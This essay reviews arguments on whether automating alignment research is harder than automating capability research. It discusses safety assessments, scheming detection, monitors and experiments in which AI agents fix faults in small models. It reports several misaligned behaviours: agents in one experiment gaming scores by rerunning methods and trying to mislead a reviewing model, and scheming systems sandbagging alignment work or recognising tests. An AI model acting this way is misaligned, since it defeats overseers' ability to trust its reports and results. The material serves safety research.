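1. Capability researchers can find out whether an idea worked by looking at outcomes such as benchmark scores or revenue, and a failed attempt does little harm.
2. Alignment researchers can't do this for the failure that worries them most, a powerful system that turns against people. They cannot stage that failure, learn from it and try again.
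3. They therefore rely on indirect evidence, and people are not good at judging what it shows about the real case.
4. In capability research, later outcomes expose the mistakes that reviewers miss. In alignment research, those mistakes can survive until it is too late to correct them.

This holds even if alignment researchers, human or AI, do equally good work. Suppose verifier B reviews 100 research ideas in each field, half of them good. As with the memos, 36% of the ideas it approves are bad. A capability team can then test each approved idea in a small training run. If the runs expose nine in ten of the bad ideas and all the good ones pass, about 5% of the remaining ideas are bad. For an alignment team without such a test, 36% are still bad. The numbers are invented, but they show how two fields with equally poor reviewers could end up with very different error rates.

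### Feedback that is safe to collect

Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the first two premises as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but may not show what it does in a person. Every field has some direct tests and some safe ones, and some fields have many more in between.

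Griffin thinks capability research has plenty of intermediate steps. A developer who wants an AI that makes money could train it to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and then the valuation of a company by any legal means. Each step targets the goal more directly and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually. Even a company irresponsible enough to try the last step could probably learn from several attempts.

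In alignment research, the most direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person), observe the catastrophe and correct the training. Safe tests, such as asking human evaluators whether research looks good, are indirect, and Griffin is suspicious of them.

Griffin claims that reading a benchmark score harms nobody, not that automating capability research is safe. Such automation may well produce a dangerous system, but the argument only requires the feedback to be safe.

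How much this matters depends partly on whether researchers can learn anything about much more capable models from experiments on today's. It also depends on how gradually capabilities grow, because evidence about one system is more useful if the next is only slightly different. A commenter on Griffin's note describes recent progress as rapid but very continuous, and finds that somewhat reassuring. However, Griffin warns that if the asymmetry persisted while AI systems improved their own successors, automated alignment research could fail even if the problem had a solution.

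### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe how such a failure could happen even if all the AI researchers are trying to help. A company's staff and its current AI system study whether the next system is safe. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the company puts the new system to work, partly on helping to assess its successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect all the later ones.

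Two judgements in this process are particularly hard to check. The first is how to interpret indirect evidence. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they give it honesty tests, examine its internal workings, or study weaker models with deliberately planted faults. Someone then has to decide how much a good result shows about the system in real use.

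The second is how to combine results whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong, even though each is otherwise sound.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the company starts out thinking it equally likely that the system is scheming or not. Each paper reports one test. A system that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the shared theory is wrong, the tests can't detect scheming at all, and every system passes. Let a be the probability that the theory is wrong. After n passes, the probability that the system is scheming is

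L / (1 + L), where L = a + (1 − a) / 2ⁿ

If the theory is certain to be right, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, they reduce it only to 9.2%, more than ninety times as high. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would lower this to 9.1%. Research that halved the chance that the theory is wrong, to 5%, would lower it to 4.8%, so one paper on the theory could reduce the probability more than any number of further tests.

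People make this kind of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when AI does the research, partly because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to share errors. AI can also produce far more papers than people can, which makes hidden connections between them harder to find. And it makes mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI doing research might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested what the test is about.

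The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at the same time.

None of the remedies that Bowkis and colleagues discuss is complete. An AI could pick out the few most important papers, but then people would have to trust its choice. Debate can narrow a dispute to one point that a judge can check, but a safety assessment has to weigh many uncertain and related results together. They also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and scoring those papers by how well another AI can use them to predict the original conclusions. This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but it probably wouldn't remove a false assumption that all the original papers shared, because new papers that kept the assumption would score very well.

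In other fields, real-world results eventually correct many such mistakes. A capability team misled by ten related papers would train the system and get disappointing scores. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment research would be worse off than psychology if the first clear sign of an error came from a dangerous system already in use. This argument is about future systems, though, and Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often safety assessments contain such errors.

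### The case for symmetry

Carlsmith replies that alignment research has much more in common with other research than this argument suggests. Poor evaluation harms capability research too. A company might ask an AI for a plan to build a more general system and get one that flatters the company's mistaken ideas about how to do it. The plan would fail, slowing progress.

AI companies could make a great deal of money selling AI that designs products, devises business strategies and finds treatments for cancer, but this work is also hard to evaluate before its outcome is known. They therefore have good reason to find better ways of evaluating it. If they succeed in biology, Carlsmith expects the methods to work for much of alignment research too.

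This expectation rests on comparing how people evaluate three kinds of research. In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, they mainly check whether a precise measure improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These questions are fuzzier, but biologists and physicists have a good record of answering them because they can run more experiments and check one another's mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the far future, people can only think and argue, and they never see the answer in time.

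Capability researchers have many metrics to improve, but they also need normal science, since someone has to form hypotheses and interpret results. Much alignment research is also normal science. In one study that Carlsmith lists, researchers tested whether auditing methods could uncover hidden objectives in language models. In another, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. Such experiments have clear results, and other researchers can repeat them.

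Alignment researchers even have some advantages. They can inspect every part of a model and rerun an experiment as often as they like, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. Their experiments run at the speed of a computer and often need less computing power than capability experiments.

Carlsmith also sets a modest goal. AI systems only have to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, not solve the alignment of superintelligence straight away. People already have some practice in judging expert-level work. A company could then use large numbers of these systems to improve its evaluation methods, for example by running many more experiments with planted errors or with research results that a model hasn't seen.

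People can evaluate the system that does the work as well as the work itself. A manager who would miss a deliberately hidden bug may still be able to rely on an employee's code if there is good evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything. Researchers could look for similar evidence by training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones they can still grade. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on even harder problems.

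This shows that much alignment research clearly has useful feedback, and that oversight doesn't depend entirely on checking finished work. It answers the premise less well for the failure that matters most, because even well-run experiments on a model that cannot do serious harm are only indirect evidence about one that can.

### Where the comparison becomes weaker

Carlsmith's caveats are substantial. Equal error rates in capabilities and safety research could have very unequal consequences. If an error spoils a training run, the company loses time and money and starts again, but it may not get another chance after an error in its argument that a powerful system is safe to use.

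Timing is another problem. A company might automate capability research before turning to biology, so the commercial solutions for biology would arrive after most of the dangerous progress. Or it might get good results on fuzzy tasks only by training on precise ones until the system became generally capable. Alignment researchers would then have to wait for a more powerful, and perhaps more dangerous, system before it could help them much.

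Some alignment research is also conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Researchers have to work out which dangers to look for, how to combine the evidence about a system and which overall strategy to follow. People have a poor record of settling such questions. Carlsmith is unsure whether this makes them harder to automate, because current models are fairly good at philosophy and philosophy doesn't require waiting for laboratory results. But even if models can answer these questions quickly, that doesn't make it easier to tell which answers are right.

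Scheming would weaken the comparison further. A scheming system could do excellent capability research and deliberately poor alignment research, so its success at capability research would be little evidence that its alignment research was good.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces, but can judge alignment only by fallible human opinion. The reader added that a company can recover from nearly any failure in capability research. Capability research might simply be easier to automate, the reader thought, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the difference. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

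Another reader doubted that normal science is as easy to evaluate as Carlsmith suggests, and gave an example from biology. Two published measurements of how fast the brain reabsorbs certain signalling chemicals gave about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only produce the same two numbers. The reader believed one measurement rested on a false assumption about what it measured, and that noticing this took conceptual thinking. Carlsmith replied that researchers could probably test the explanation once someone had suggested it, and that this is why normal science is easier to evaluate.

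The reader answered that people can check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith pointed out that capability research has a similar problem, since an AI asked for better ways to build models might also fail to mention the best one.

Omissions have different consequences in capability research and safety assessment. A capability researcher needs a few ideas that work, and loses only some progress by missing others. Someone assessing whether a system is safe needs to know that they haven't missed any serious flaw. This asymmetry seems real, and it doesn't depend on which field has the better reviewers.

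### Which commercial fixes would carry over

Carlsmith's argument from commerce assumes that companies will solve the evaluation problem in a way that also helps alignment research. Greenblatt agrees that companies will have to fix much of the overselling and cheating in current models before they can fully automate capability research. But they could do this in several ways, with very different effects on safety.

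| How companies might fix the problem | What safety research would gain |
|---|---|
| Collect good data and grades for capability tasks that are fairly easy to check | Perhaps little, beyond work that resembles ordinary machine-learning research |
| Aim AI research at easily measured goals and make models extremely good at reaching them | No help with work that is harder to check |
| Develop oversight methods for tasks on which people mostly agree | Help with some parts, but far from enough to hand the work over to AI |
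| Find general methods that make good performance carry over from one kind of task to another | Most or all of what it needs if models aren't scheming, but little protection if they are |

Carlsmith's hope requires something like the last two rows. The first two seem easier for a company in a hurry, because they avoid the tasks that nobody can grade. Greenblatt doesn't say how likely each row is, and companies will probably use a mixture of them.

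One of Greenblatt's main reasons for doubting commercial incentives is that safety research will eventually need AI systems to work alone on very confusing questions, such as how to align a system far more capable than people, and customers don't pay much for that. Greenblatt thinks the tendency to oversell probably harms safety research only modestly more than capability research at present. The difference should grow as companies fix the faults that cost them money. Researchers could test this prediction by tracking how often models oversell their work in each field over time.

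Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* offers a way to measure the asymmetry by comparing the research effort needed to reach a given level of capability with the extra effort needed to keep systems at that level trustworthy on work that people can't check. A careful company can fairly easily manage the extra effort if it is a tenth of the main effort, but if it is ten times the main effort, the company will fall far behind its competitors unless something slows them down too.

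Redwood Research doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but expects the extra effort to shrink eventually. Work on trustworthiness probably depends more on thinking and less on computing power than capability work does, so it should benefit more when AI can do large amounts of thinking. The essay gives a chance of perhaps more than 90% that AI systems could manage the risks with only a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as a month. That figure applies only if people have already handed the work to systems that are good and trustworthy enough, which is hard to establish without a verifier.

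### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

AI systems can already do some alignment research very well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps.

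1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, and chooses a method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the score for all the agents to see.

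For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result)

The total is the geometric mean of these shares, so uneven progress lowers it. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its total is zero.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

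Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, though Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the human researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

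In a fairer comparison, some agents started from a human idea and others chose their own. After 30 runs of each kind, the two groups had done about equally well. On these tasks, at least, the agents didn't seem to need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start. They also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The check on general abilities was loose enough to miss a loss of 11 to 13 points. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each loss was within the statistical margin, but a loss in every case is unlikely to be due to chance.

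These results show that some alignment research has a safe outcome signal. For these ten faults, the signal is as quick and harmless as a capability benchmark, and AI can use it in the same way. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers had already studied widely, and needed benchmarks to measure each one. They acknowledge that their results can't show how well the agents would do on a fault that nobody knows how to measure. They also worry that serious faults may appear only when a system works for days at a time. Each test would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

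The experiment also bears on the premise that indirect evidence can mislead. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, it was a poor guide, because the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. With several benchmarks, the improvement did carry over. This remedy depends on the measures not sharing a flaw, which the ten-papers example shows can be hard to establish. The additional audits by Chen and colleagues used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both questioner and judge.

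Another monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight cases, it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the figure covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

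In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is a small version of the process that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which one system helps to make its successor safe. It worked well by the available measure, an automated audit, although the early version had already received some alignment training.

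### How far agents have got with capability research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's own research can be done by AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
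| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones in seven months, as one would expect if capability research gives AI plenty of good feedback. But success varied widely with the kind of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code is fairly easy to test, because one can check whether it returns the right output quickly enough. Good verification evidently isn't enough to make a task easy for AI, and it can't explain all the differences between tasks.

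People still make many of the judgements. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Staff still set research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. To this extent, the lack of a verifier also slows the automation of capability research, as Carlsmith argues.

A lack of reliable verification may not hold back the research itself as much. A few people can choose the direction while agents run the experiments, and bad choices will often show up in the results. Fortune also reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. The company is clearly willing to pay for this arrangement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its researchers who used coding agents most heavily ran up bills of as much as $23,000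 a day for them.

These figures can't show whether the effect is equal. To find out, researchers would need success rates on alignment tasks of the same length, with reliable grades for tasks that call for judgement. Verification may also not be the main obstacle. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, criticises the expectation that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. That expectation has led some forecasters to think that most alignment research will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends mainly on building institutions that can use automated research. If so, alignment research could fall behind even with good verifiers.

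Outsiders also find it hard to judge the speed of capability research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had unusually extensive access to private company data, but still couldn't say definitely whether Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had, though it agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

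### A safety assessment of current models

Companies already write something close to the overall safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic builds a chain of claims to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and is unknown to Anthropic. To support it, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones and the results of its alignment tests.

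These are different kinds of evidence, but their errors could be related, as in the ten-papers example. If Anthropic's tests can't detect a certain kind of misalignment, they would have missed it in the earlier models too. The good record of those models and the good results of the new ones would then be misleading for the same reason. One possible cause, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

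In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

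This supports the premise that people have trouble judging what indirect evidence shows about alignment. It doesn't show that the evidence has misled anyone so far, since METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion. But the reason METR relied on most will become weaker as models improve. A company that makes its models more capable reduces that margin of safety, and the argument then has to depend more on the evidence about alignment.

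Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
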